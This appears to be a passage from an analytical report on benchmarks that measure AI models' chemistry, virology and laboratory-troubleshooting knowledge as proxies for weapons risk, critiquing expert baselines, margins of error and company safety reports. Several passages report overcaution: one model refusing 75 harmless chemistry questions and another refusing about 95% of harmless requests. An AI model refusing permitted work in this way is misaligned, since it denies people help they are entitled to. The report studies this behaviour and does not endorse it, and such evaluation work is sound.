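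Contamination and shortcuts both raise WMDP scores, so they can lead a developer using it as a rule-out test to suspect a harmless model, but not to clear a model that has hazardous knowledge.

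## Chemistry tests on which models beat the average chemist

WMDP's 408 chemistry questions concern knowledge close to weapons work. ChemBench has more than 2,700 questions on ordinary chemistry, from basic university material to hard problems. Adrian Mirza, Kevin Jablonka and colleagues, mainly at the University of Jena, published it in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025. The best models scored higher than the average chemist who took the test, but the result concerns general chemistry, and that average is easier to beat than it sounds.

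### Scores on ChemBench

Jablonka writes in *Behind the ChemBench Paper* that his group collected questions for months without knowing whether 20% or 80% would be a good score. To find out, they asked colleagues to take the test. The files stored molecules as text strings, which most chemists find hard to read, so the group built a website that drew the molecules as diagrams.

Nineteen chemists took part, according to the university's own account (Körner, *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry*). They answered only some of the questions and, for part of the study, could use Google or chemistry software. The models had to rely on what they had learned in training. The researchers also tested two AI agents that could use outside tools, but these did worse than the best models.

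Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions*, a report on the preprint, says that models consistently beat the chemists in every topic area. Jablonka is more cautious, writing that leading models do better than people on "significant portions" of the test and that many models outperform the PhD students in the study. Körner calls the participants experienced experts, which is hard to reconcile with the group including PhD students.

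OpenAI's o1 got 64% of the full set of questions right, the best published result. This figure is not directly comparable with the chemists' scores, because the chemists answered fewer questions. *A Cloud-based Multi-Agentic Workflow for Science* (Acharya, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports how far its own research assistant scored from the best of 31 earlier models in each ChemBench topic. The best earlier scores in the table were calculated from those gaps, and may belong to different models in different topics.

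| Topic | Best of the 31 models | Acharya and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|
| General chemistry | 93% | 93% |
| Inorganic chemistry | 90% | 84% |
| Physical chemistry | 89% | 82% |
| Technical chemistry | 85% | 75% |
| Organic chemistry | 82% | 85% |
| Materials science | 80% | 74% |
| Analytical chemistry | 62% | 59% |
| Chemical preference | 60% | 56% |
| Toxicity and safety | 48% | 42% |
| All questions | 64% | 61% |

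The overall score depends heavily on how many questions each topic has. Acharya and colleagues' system scored 61% because the topics where it did badly contain many of the questions. It would average 72% if the nine topics counted equally. A developer could change the overall score by ten points just by weighting the topics differently.

Models were weakest on toxicity and safety, the topic closest to chemical hazards. They also did badly on questions that require reasoning about a molecule's structure. Körner gives the example of predicting a molecule's nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum, which chemists use to work out how its atoms are connected. The models sometimes made basic errors on these questions in confidently worded answers.

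The researchers also checked whether a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy. If it did, answers given with 90% confidence would be right about 90% of the time. The best models often gave wrong answers with great confidence, while the chemists hesitated more and sometimes admitted they did not know. A chemist may spot such an error, but a novice can judge the answer by little except the model's tone.

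These scores come from older models. The o1 model dates from late 2024, and the system Acharya and colleagues described in January 2026 runs on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, both from early 2025. Nobody appears to have published a ChemBench score for a 2026 frontier model.

### The average chemist

Chemists specialise, but ChemBench covers the whole subject. Someone who has spent ten years on polymers may have done no inorganic chemistry since university. The table shows invented scores for three chemists and a model on a test divided equally among eight fields.

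| | Field 1 | Each of the other seven fields | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in field 1 | 90% | 20% | 29% |
| First generalist | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Second generalist | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Model | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The specialist has the lowest average of the three chemists, but she is the best one to ask about a problem in field 1. The model has a higher average than all three but scores 30 points lower than she does in that field.

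Comparing scores field by field has the same problem if the human figure is still an average. The three chemists average 55% in field 1, so the model's 60% beats their average there too. With eight such specialists, one for each field, the human average would be 29% in every field and overall, but the group would score 90% if each question went to the specialist in that field.

The relevant comparison for misuse depends on whom the user could otherwise ask. A model that is fairly good at everything may help a person working alone more than its margin over the average chemist suggests, because that person has no specialists to consult. An organisation that can hire a specialist for each step gains less from the model's breadth.

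The result also depends on who takes the test and which questions are on it. On SUPERChem, a set of harder problems that include images, second-year chemistry students averaged 40.3% and GPT-5 scored 38.5%, according to Peking University, whose chemists helped build the test. Second-year students are still studying several branches of chemistry, so they may do better on a broad exam than professionals who have specialised.

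### Chemistry results from 2026

Newer tests show that models have become very good at reading and describing molecules. *onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026) tested 13 models on 800 questions about the properties of single molecules, such as weight or number of rings. Claude Opus 5 scored 95.9%. Claude Fable 5 declined 75 of the questions, although none were about hazards. When those 75 were passed to Opus 5, Fable 5's score was 96.4%, which put it first. With refusals counted as wrong, it scored 87.5% and ranked well down the list.

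The same models did much worse at predicting whether reactions would succeed in a laboratory. Wang and colleagues at Onepot AI, a company building an automated chemistry laboratory, tested them on 640 unpublished reactions of eight types from their own experiments, half of which had succeeded. A simple statistical formula beat every model on seven of the eight types, and Opus 5 did best on the other. The formula had an advantage because Wang and colleagues had fitted it to the company's own data, which the models did not have. Still, the best models did only modestly better than chance, and letting them reason for longer did not help much.

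A second task was to choose which of two catalysts had worked, and no model did significantly better than chance. The task had only 95 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so a model could have been slightly better than chance without the result being significant.

OpenAI found a similar split in its own models with MedChemBench, which it introduced in *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* The test has 99 problems based on 117 papers and patents in drug research. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit, GPT-6 Astra 83.3% and GPT-6.1 Sol 82.0%. With so few problems, chance could produce a gap of up to about 10 points between two of these scores, so the overall scores cannot rank the three models. All three clearly beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which earned 58.2%.

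GPT-6 Astra scored 95.4% on molecular structure questions but earned about half the credit for choosing compounds and predicting numerical properties, according to Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026). It solved one structure problem in all ten attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all ten. OpenAI could not rule out that its models had seen the source papers in training, which would matter most for the parts where they did well.

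Models still struggle to work out a molecule's structure from spectra, one of the weaknesses found in the ChemBench study. In 2025 GPT-5 scored 0.85 out of 1 on planning how to make a molecule but 0.23 on identifying one from NMR data, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*. On ChemIQ, another chemistry test, it got 3 of 50 questions right on a harder kind of NMR problem, according to the blog post *GPT-5 achieves state-of-the-art chemical intelligence*. The best model in *MolQuest* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash, identified 51.5% of molecules. In *LabOPBench* (2026), which tests laboratory decisions, none of eight models reached 50% on the NMR questions, though there were only 42 of these. These tests are too different to show a trend.

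*FrontierScience* (2026) found the same gap between exams and research across several sciences. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on olympiad-style science problems and 25% on problems taken from research. A high score on a broad chemistry exam is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve the practical problems of making something new.

### Tests of chemical hazards

Making a toxic compound requires much of the same knowledge as general chemistry. But a model's ChemBench score could rise a great deal because it got better at physical chemistry or materials science, without the model learning anything useful for a weapon. Even the toxicity and safety questions mostly test knowledge that protects people, and a low score on them does not show that a model does not know how to cause harm.

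Apart from WMDP's 408 chemistry questions, few public tests are designed to measure hazardous chemical knowledge, so testers supplement them with questions from other sets. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed 18 models on the WMDP questions, ChemBench's toxicity and safety questions, and material from SciKnowEval and SOSBench. It gives the expert baseline for WMDP chemistry as 43.3%, about what someone would score by knowing a quarter of the answers and guessing the rest. Specialisation is presumably part of the reason for this low score too.

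Shanghai AI Lab sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Yellow calls for stronger protections, and red calls for a halt. The lab could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and said a firmer finding would need detailed work on how an attack might unfold.

Other chemical-hazard tests don't measure weapons knowledge. *ChEmREF* (2025) tests whether models could help emergency crews deal with chemical spills, using questions on 1,035 hazardous materials. A model could improve on all three of its tasks without becoming more useful to an attacker. The best scores were 68.0% for converting between chemical names and formulas, 52.7% for recommending a response to an incident and 63.9% on multiple-choice questions from safety exams.

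Several more tests examine whether a model refuses. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) describes ChemSafetyBench, which has more than 30,000 samples and tests how responsibly models handle dangerous chemical information. Wang and colleagues included a smaller test of this kind, with 282 compounds. Fifty are harmless, and the rest range from substances banned in sport to chemical-warfare agents. Their main score rewards a model for refusing the hazardous requests and for answering the harmless ones:

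A = √(c × q)

Here c is the share of harmless requests the model answers, and q is the share of hazardous requests it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Muse Spark 1.1, from Meta, refused almost every hazardous request but also about 95% of the harmless ones, so it scored about 23%. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at about 85%, and Fable 5 scored about 84%.

Such a score describes a model's safeguards. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the chemistry in the answers was correct, so a model that answered a hazardous request may have given useless instructions, and one that refused may have been able to give correct ones. The second case is more worrying for an open-weight model, because anyone with the parameters can train the model to stop refusing.

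### Chemistry in company safety reports

Companies rely heavily on the WMDP questions for their chemical testing. Reflection AI used them to assess Beam's knowledge of chemical weapons. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) adds a set of questions written by specialists, in which the model must recognise chemicals from pictures of their structures, judge how hazardous they are and respond appropriately. Amazon's biological testing also includes the Virology Capabilities Test and a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, but its report lists no chemical counterpart to either.

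The imbalance is greater in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. Anthropic states that it did no dedicated chemical weapons red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from a model. It also held no expert red-teaming sessions in biology, because it judged that Opus 5 did not go beyond its existing Claude Mythos 5. But it ran five automated tests relevant to biological weapons and lists none for chemical weapons.

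Anthropic monitors use of Opus 5 for chemical risks and runs filters that block the most serious weapons content. It also treats the model as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons to people with basic technical training, and applies the matching safeguards, though it hasn't proved that the model has this ability. A chemical test would probably have changed little for that threshold.

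The higher threshold concerns new kinds of weapon, and Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 does not cross it. This threshold also covers both chemical and biological weapons, but the two relevant automated tests are about RNA sequences and the protein shells of viruses. Anthropic also compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5 on a protein-design project. A model could have become much better at designing toxic chemicals without the improvement showing up in any of this work. The card does include an organic chemistry test, but it appears among the general life sciences results, separate from the assessment of weapons risk.

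## The Virology Capabilities Test after models passed the experts

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), one of the biology tests in company safety reports, has a much fairer human comparison than ChemBench. Virologists answered VCT questions only in their own specialities, while chemists answered ChemBench questions from across their subject. Jasper Götting and colleagues published the VCT in April 2025 as a joint project of SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. The virologists averaged 22.1%, and the best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%. Companies have since reported scores of up to 67%, which still leaves about a third of the questions wrong.

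### How virologists wrote the questions

Each of VCT's 322 troubleshooting questions describes a laboratory problem and asks what went wrong or what to do next, and 221 include an image. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the test was meant to cover knowledge that virologists pick up in lab meetings and corridor conversations and that textbooks seldom contain.

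The team recruited virologists, some of them at a conference of the American Society for Virology. Each had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was nearly six years. Sixty-eight experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and neither the writers nor the reviewers knew who the others were. People outside the field then tried to answer the questions by searching the web, and the team dropped the ones they could answer. These checks removed more than a third of the submitted questions.

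The team left out general molecular and cell biology, which SecureBio now covers in a separate test, and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. It kept virology methods with both harmful and beneficial uses, and closely related ones. All are standard research techniques, so SecureBio cautions that the test does not measure hazard itself. VCT is a proxy for hazardous knowledge, but it tests practical judgement, unlike WMDP, a similar proxy that mostly tests facts.

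Testers can run VCT with open answers, but they normally use a strict select-all format. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a format in which each question lists 4 to 10 statements and the model must identify all the correct ones. Blind guessing succeeds at most about 7% of the time.

The format also makes differences in knowledge look larger than they are. If every question had five independent statements, the share of statements judged correctly would be the fifth root of the score, or about 74% for the virologists, who scored 22.1%, and about 85% for o3, which scored 43.8%. These figures are only a rough guide because real questions vary in length and difficulty. But an expert who scores 22% may often get a question wrong by misjudging just one statement.

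### The virologists' score

About three dozen experts set the baseline, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The team asked each expert which areas they knew best and chose questions to match. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary on the results, adds that no expert received a question they had helped write or review. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource, including the internet, except language models and colleagues.

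The test's design let the researchers compare each expert with a model on just the questions that the expert had answered, which were in the expert's own specialty. This is a stricter comparison than one between average scores. On these questions, o3 beat 94% of the experts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.6% on the whole test, beat 81%, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33.6%, beat 75%.

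These percentages are fairly coarse because each of the roughly 36 experts accounts for nearly three percentage points. A figure of 94% means that about two experts did as well as o3 or better. Each expert also answered only part of the test, so a few lucky or unlucky answers could change that person's place relative to the model. If someone with a true success rate of 22% answered 20 questions, the standard error of the score would be about 9 points.

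SecureBio found that the first model to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before the test came out. That model did not use the extended reasoning that companies introduced later in 2024. Because leading models had already passed the experts when VCT came out, a developer that treated the experts' average score as its threshold for concern could never have used the test to rule out danger in a leading model, though it could still do so for weaker ones.

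### Scores from 2026

SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The model scored 52.0% and did not refuse any questions. It outscored every expert, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before in SecureBio's tests. Most later scores come from the companies that developed the models.

The table includes the rough conversion to single statements, on the assumption of five statements per question.

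| Model or group | Tester and date | Score | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists, own specialities | SecureBio, 2025 | 22.1% | 74% |
| o3 | SecureBio, 2025 | 43.8% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | SecureBio, April 2026 | 52.0% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 47% | 86% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 56% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 59% | 90% |
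| Grok 4.6 | xAI, August 2026 | 67.4% | 92% |

xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 reports the highest score, 65.5%, for the previous model, Grok 4.5. As with WMDP, xAI ran the test without its usual safeguards. The card also lists a score of 47.8% on Biosecurity VCT, an internal xAI question set that includes requests a model should refuse. Scores on that set are not comparable with VCT scores.

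This table is not a reliable way to rank models from different companies. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 54% for Grok 4.20 and 55% for Grok 4, a 2025 model. Yet in the same month SecureBio described GPT-5.5's 52.0% as higher than the score of any leading model it had tested. Either SecureBio had not tested these Grok models or it had measured lower scores for them than xAI did. Testers can differ in their reasoning settings, how they handle images and how many attempts they allow, and xAI gives no margin of error or number of runs for its VCT scores.

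xAI's own scores rose by 11.5 points from Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.5. By Miller's rule for two separate averages, chance could plausibly produce a gap of about 7.5 points between scores at this level. The improvement is therefore probably real, unless xAI changed its way of running the test in between. The further 1.9 points from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 could easily be chance.

### Two margins of error

SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3% without defining the margin. The margin is almost certainly the variation between repeated runs on the same questions, because it is far too small to cover the error from having a limited number of questions. For 322 questions, Miller's formula gives a standard error of √(0.52 × 0.48/322), or 2.8 points, about nine times as large. SecureBio averaged at least ten runs, but even wrongly counting ten runs as 3,220 separate questions would give a standard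 error of 0.9 points.

That margin is useful for judging how GPT-5.5 does on these particular questions. The model would probably score very close to 52% if SecureBio ran it again in the same way. For virology troubleshooting in general, the larger margin is the relevant one. GPT-5.5's success rate on all the questions that virologists might have written to the same specification could plausibly be anywhere from about 46.5% to 57.5%.

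Opus 5 scored 59%, with a standard error of √(0.59 × 0.41/322), or 2.7 points, and a 95% interval of about 54% to 64%. Mythos 5's score of 56% is well inside that interval. The models differ by 3 points, but chance alone could plausibly produce a gap of 7.6 points, or about 5.4 if their answers have a correlation of 0.5. We therefore can't tell from these scores which model is better at virology.

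Anthropic's next results show how little the models' ranking means. For its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic updated its VCT software to support newer models' reasoning settings and retested the older models. Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Anthropic does not regard the changes as meaningful differences in the models' ability to help with known weapons. The shift of 3 or 4 points from new test software is a good reason to ignore gaps of that size elsewhere.

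The July scores may also be slightly too high. Anthropic tested several versions of each model from different stages of training, including one without safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test. This is a sensible way to estimate the most a model can do, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck, and the effect grows with the number of versions tested.

Developers can still use VCT to see whether a new model knows much more practical virology than the last one, but not to rank close competitors. Opus 4.8 scored 47% and Opus 5 scored 59% with the older software, and this 12-point gap is well beyond the chance margin of about 7.7 points. The test is less precise for models that cannot read images, because only 101 of the questions are text-only. At a score of 59%, the standard error on those questions is nearly 5 points. Text-only scores are also not comparable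 with scores on the full test.

### Whether 22.1% is a fair expert score

The most serious objection to the baseline is that the experts had to work without the colleagues they depended on every day. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally show the results to colleagues, and the SecureBio article describes its author doing so as a PhD student. The rules also banned language models, but that probably mattered little in 2025. The team later asked some of the participants whether they used such models in their work, and all of them said no.

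SecureBio largely accepts this reading of the result. The test's answer key records how a few virologists agreed each problem should be solved. Individual experts were worse at finding that consensus than the team had expected, and models were surprisingly good at it. SecureBio attributes this to models having combined scattered information from papers, online forums and patents, so their answers reflect "the wisdom of the crowd". On this view, VCT compares one person with something like the pooled advice of many.

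As with ChemBench, this matters little for a user who works alone. A well-staffed laboratory already has such advice, so 22.1% is too low a standard for its members.

A team would be a better baseline for laboratory work. The Hindustan Times article from May 2026 gives scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models and describes them as "on a par with the performance of teams of the top human virologists". It does not identify the study behind the comparison, the size of the teams or the questions they answered, so the claim needs confirmation.

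A team of experts could plausibly score in the fifties, at least arithmetically. If five experts each judged 74% of statements correctly, made unrelated mistakes and settled every statement by majority vote, the group would judge about 88% of statements correctly. It would get about 54% of five-statement questions entirely right, compared with 22% for each member alone. Real experts have often learned the same things from the same sources, so their mistakes overlap and voting would help less. But a team can also discuss a problem and defer to whoever has met it before, which this calculation leaves out. If real teams do score in the fifties, many leading models are at about the level of a good team, and the claim that they are far beyond human virologists applies only to individuals.

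Limited time and uneven effort may also have lowered the experts' scores. Half an hour is short for a laboratory problem that might take days to solve, and some participants may have tried harder than others. This would matter more if models had beaten only the average expert, but GPT-5.5 also outscored the best participants on their own questions, and it is unlikely that every one of three dozen specialists made little effort.

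The gap is also now much larger than it was in 2025. If more time and stronger incentives had doubled the experts' average to 44%, o3 would have been level with the average expert and the original finding would largely disappear. Opus 5 would still be about 15 points ahead and Grok 4.6 about 23. Doubts about the experts' effort therefore weaken the claims made when the test came out more than they weaken claims about the newest models.

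Another complaint is that the questions were chosen to be hard. The team dropped every question whose answer non-experts could find on the web, and those were the questions on which internet access would have helped the experts most. The average of 22.1% therefore reflects how virologists do on problems that are hard to look up, and should not be read as a measure of their competence in daily work. But the filter also removed questions that would have been easy for the models, which were trained on much of the same web, so it is unclear whether it favoured the experts or the models.

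The all-or-nothing scoring applied to both sides too, so it cannot explain why models scored higher unless they are better at the format itself, for instance at deciding whether a half-true statement should count. But it does exaggerate their lead. By the rough conversion above, scores of 22.1% and 59% correspond to judging 74% and 90% of statements correctly, a difference of 16 points instead of 37. The stricter figure may still be more relevant for someone who needs every part of the advice to be right.

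xAI makes a more general point about the baselines for all its biology tests, which it thinks probably underestimate experts with experience in the domain of a particular question. VCT goes some way to meet this by giving people questions in their own areas. But the experts chose those areas themselves, and a speciality in virology can cover many methods. Someone may know a family of viruses very well and never have used the technique in the question. The person who wrote the question from his or her own failed experiment would presumably do better, though the rules rightly kept authors away from their own questions.

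A developer who finds these objections convincing might raise its threshold for concern well above the experts' average of 22.1%. AI Frontiers warns that a company could set the threshold so high that real virologists, who have enough skill to cause serious harm, would score below it and count as no cause for concern. The warning has some force, since a model could outscore every expert in the study and still fall below a threshold of 60%. But the analogy is incomplete, because a virologist who scores 22% also has practical skill, access to a laboratory and years of judgement, which the test does not cover and a model with the same score lacks. Anthropic has kept its threshold at the experts' average, so each of its recent models easily exceeds it and the result alone can no longer rule anything out.

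### How far the best models are from the ceiling

Grok 4.6 scored 67.4%, answering about 217 of the 322 questions correctly. If the answer key had no errors, models could still improve on the remaining third of the test, and VCT would be far from saturated even though every leading model has outscored the experts.

The answer key probably contains some errors. While testing models, SecureBio noticed a few questions on which the models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, and it began to consider how to measure progress once "expert knowledge stops being a reliable yardstick". Because the answers are a consensus among a few people, a model could lose marks for a correct answer when those people were wrong, or gain marks by repeating a common belief that an experiment would refute.

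Strict scoring increases the effect of any such errors in the key. If the key were wrong about 3% of individual statements, at random, about 14% of five-statement questions would contain at least one error. A model that judged every statement correctly would then score about 86%. With ten statements per question, it would score about 74%, not far above Grok 4.6's score. Nobody appears to have published an error rate for VCT's key, so the highest achievable score could be anywhere from just above the best current scores to nearly 100%.

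Specialists could recheck the disputed questions, as with WMDP, but they would need to work in groups because single experts did poorly at finding the consensus. Even groups might repeat a mistake that is common in the field. The only real check for those questions would be to run the experiment, which would cost far more than marking a test and, for some of the methods in VCT, would need a specialised laboratory.

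## Protocol and troubleshooting tests

Biologists follow protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for laboratory procedures, and often have to work out why one has failed. Several tests measure whether a model can help with this outside virology, which the Virology Capabilities Test covers. Most of them give the model a protocol with a deliberate error. Whether the best models appear better or worse than scientists depends a good deal on whether the questions are multiple-choice or require written answers.

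### ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench

ProtocolQA is a set of 108 questions in LAB-Bench, which FutureHouse published in July 2024. Each question presents a published protocol with one serious error added, describes the bad result that would follow, and asks how to fix the procedure. In the original version, the model chooses the fix from a list. PhD-level scientists scored 79% on this version, and OpenAI's o1-preview, released two months after the test, scored 81%.

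A two-point lead on so few questions is too small to be meaningful. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen found that scores on ProtocolQA had more than doubled by April 2025, but he did not list the test among those on which models beat experts. Models had therefore matched scientists but not clearly outperformed them.

In BioLP-bench, which Ivanov published in August 2024, a model must find and explain a mistake planted in a protocol, without answer choices. A second model grades the reply. Graduate students scored 38% and o1-preview scored 36%. Ivanov could not afford to recruit more experienced scientists, so the human scores on the two tests come from people with different levels of training.

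The same models can compare differently on the two tests. GPT-4o scored 53% on ProtocolQA and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48%, but on BioLP-bench GPT-4o scored 17% and Claude 7%. Chance partly explains this, since it could plausibly produce a 13-point gap between two models on ProtocolQA. ProtocolQA is also multiple-choice, so guessing raises both scores and makes weak models look more alike.

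If its 800 samples were independent, BioLP-bench would be much more precise, with a margin of error of about 3 points for these two models. But the samples come from only 11 protocols, so the true margin could be about three times as large, as Miller found for grouped questions. The ten-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude would then only just exceed it.

Amazon ran both tests, along with WMDP and VCT, on three of its models for *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*.

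| Model | WMDP biology | ProtocolQA | BioLP-bench | VCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 1.0 Pro | 82% | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| Nova Premier | 84% | 48% | 23% | 30% |
| Nova 2.0 Lite | 82% | 49% | 24% | 29% |

Nova 1.0 Pro and Nova 2.0 Lite score the same on WMDP. On the other three tests, the newer Nova 2.0 Lite scores much higher, and the difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce, though only just on ProtocolQA. Evidently, a model can get better at finding faults in a procedure without knowing more facts. None of the tests shows a clear difference between Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite.

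Few companies publish BioLP-bench scores. xAI names the benchmark among the tests in its safety framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). LLM Stats' public score table, *BioLP-Bench*, lists only one result, xAI's self-reported 37.0% for Grok 4.1 Thinking. That is one point above the score of o1-preview, a model more than a year older, and one point below the graduate students' score.

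Models' scores on virology troubleshooting rose so much in that time that it would be odd if they had learned almost nothing about laboratory protocols. Different models may have marked the two results, and a strict marker could lower scores by rejecting a sound explanation that differs from the expected one. A long protocol may also contain plausible causes of failure besides the planted one. Until specialists check the marking, it is unclear whether 37% is far from the highest achievable score or fairly close to it.

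### ProtocolQA without the options

OpenAI rewrote the 108 ProtocolQA questions to require short written answers and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The often-quoted expert baseline of 54% is the 80th percentile of this group. Only about four of the 19 scored that high, so a model that scores below 54% may still do better than most of them.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8% in early 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% in September. Chance could plausibly produce a gap of 13 points, so this 2.4-point difference is no evidence that either model is better. Both scored about half of what o1-preview scored in 2024 with the answer options shown.

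Scientists also find the open version harder, though the comparison is between two different groups. Someone given a list of proposed fixes can check which one would explain the result, but without the list they have to notice the faulty step among many correct ones. The list must have contributed to o1-preview's 81%, and a person with a failed experiment doesn't have one.

The open version also has a weakness, because a failed experiment can have several plausible causes and the marker is looking for only one. Laurent and colleagues met this problem when they wrote ProtocolQA2, a set of 125 open questions with longer protocols. Models tended to suggest several changes at once, so the instructions now ask for a single important error. This makes the marking fairer, but a model whose second guess is right earns nothing, even though a skilled scientist might be glad to have five suggestions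 to check. A novice would have more trouble deciding which suggestion to try first, so the stricter marking is a better measure of how much a model would help a novice.

Refusals affect the score only slightly here. OpenAI's refusal correction counts every refused question as a success, which gives an upper limit on what the model might know. It raises Astra's score from 41.4% to 45.4%, or about four questions. The margin of error is about 9 points either way, so even with the correction, it is unclear whether Astra would score below 54% on a larger set of similar questions.

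### Errors that nobody can look up

ProtocolQA's questions use published protocols with errors planted in them. Anyone who has the original can find the error by comparing the two texts, and a model may have memorized the original during training. In a real laboratory, an experiment may fail because of how somebody carried it out, even if the written protocol is correct. A model could therefore do well on planted errors and be of little use to someone whose experiment had just failed.

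OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench partly to meet this objection. Scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote down protocols they had used themselves. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps substantially. They then wrote three questions per protocol, each describing the failed result of a subtle or realistic mistake in carrying it out. Other experts reviewed the questions, leaving 156 on 52 protocols.

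Twelve other scientists with PhDs took the test, and the 80th percentile of their scores was 36.4%. Astra scored 48.4% with refusals counted as failures, 63.5% with refusals counted as successes, and about 57% with refused questions left out. All three scores are above the experts' 80th percentile.

The result is less certain than it looks, because the questions come in groups of three. If a model got all three right when it understood the protocol and all three wrong when it didn't, the test would in effect have only 52 questions, and Astra's uncorrected lead of 12 points would be just within the margin of error. The true margin is probably smaller, but a mark set by two or three of 12 people is also quite uncertain.

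The comparison with ProtocolQA is some evidence that models don't depend on finding the original. The experts' 80th percentile was 18 points lower on the unpublished protocols than on the open version of ProtocolQA, while Astra scored 7 points higher on the unpublished ones, a difference small enough to be chance. If Astra had been answering ProtocolQA mainly by recalling the published texts, it would probably have done worse on the unpublished protocols. The two tests differ in other ways, including the size of the errors, so this is suggestive at best.

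The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 also found that models had surpassed PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting. Astra's failure to reach 54% on the open version of ProtocolQA is compatible with this finding, because that score represents the top fifth of a group of experts. The report also found that models with tools such as search and code execution could increasingly design workable protocols and plasmids, the small rings of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes. Writing a protocol is a different skill from correcting one because the writer has to supply every step, and a plan that looks workable can still fail in the laboratory.

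Using unpublished protocols addresses only half of the objection, because the person who wrote a TroubleshootingBench question still invented the mistake and knew that there was one right answer. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) based the tasks in *BenchBench-Protocol* on changes that scientists had really made to protocols. Their company, Benchling, sells software in which biologists keep their protocols, so the team could compare a published protocol with the version that a scientist had adapted for a new experiment. The 149 questions and their marking rubrics came from these differences, and at least two scientists with PhDs reviewed each question.

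Nine models took the test with internet access. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. The models did comparatively well at interpreting results. They did worse at troubleshooting and at choosing the approach an expert would think most likely to work. Sivakumar and colleagues attribute the difference to tacit knowledge.

This test doesn't rely on an invented error, but its rubrics count the scientist's own change as the correct one, and another change might have worked as well or better. Nobody ran the models' suggestions in a laboratory. There is also no human baseline, so 59.2% could be above or below what a working biologist would score. Most of the tasks concern ordinary work with proteins, cells and DNA, so the test measures general laboratory help and is a rather distant proxy for anything hazardous.

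### SecureBio's harder question sets

SecureBio has written three text-only tests on material that VCT leaves out. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that almost any molecular biology laboratory needs. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work on a few groups of viruses that an expert panel considered especially open to misuse, so it comes closer to weapons knowledge than VCT. World Class Biology has 96 open-ended questions on rare knowledge that SecureBio believes only a handful of leading experts possess. Its rubrics also list points that an answer must not contain.

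SecureBio ran all three on the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 that it tested in April 2026.

| Test | GPT-5.5 score | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology | 56.2% | none |
| Human Pathogen | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Biology | 53.2% | 4.9% |

GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on the first two tests. On World Class Biology, it outscored everyone except one person who had answered only two questions in their own field. As with VCT, the individual human scores are rough, but that seems unlikely to explain such a consistent result.

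The questions on the Human Pathogen test may be easier, so the model's higher score there does not mean that it knows more about dangerous viruses than about molecular biology.

Refusals make it difficult to say which model is best. To correct for them, SecureBio scores a model only on the questions it answers. Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 this way on both the Molecular Biology and Human Pathogen tests, but it refused more than half of the Molecular Biology questions and more than 90% of the Human Pathogen questions. A model presumably refuses the questions that look most dangerous. If those are also the hardest, its corrected score is too high.

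On World Class Biology, three earlier OpenAI models had higher corrected scores than GPT-5.5, ranging from 56.2% for GPT-5.2 to 63.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro. All three refused about 16% of the questions. With 96 questions, the margin of error on one score can be as much as 10 points either way, so the test cannot reliably rank these four models. It may be saturated in that it no longer distinguishes between OpenAI's models, even though all of them lose more than a third of the marks.

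### The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark

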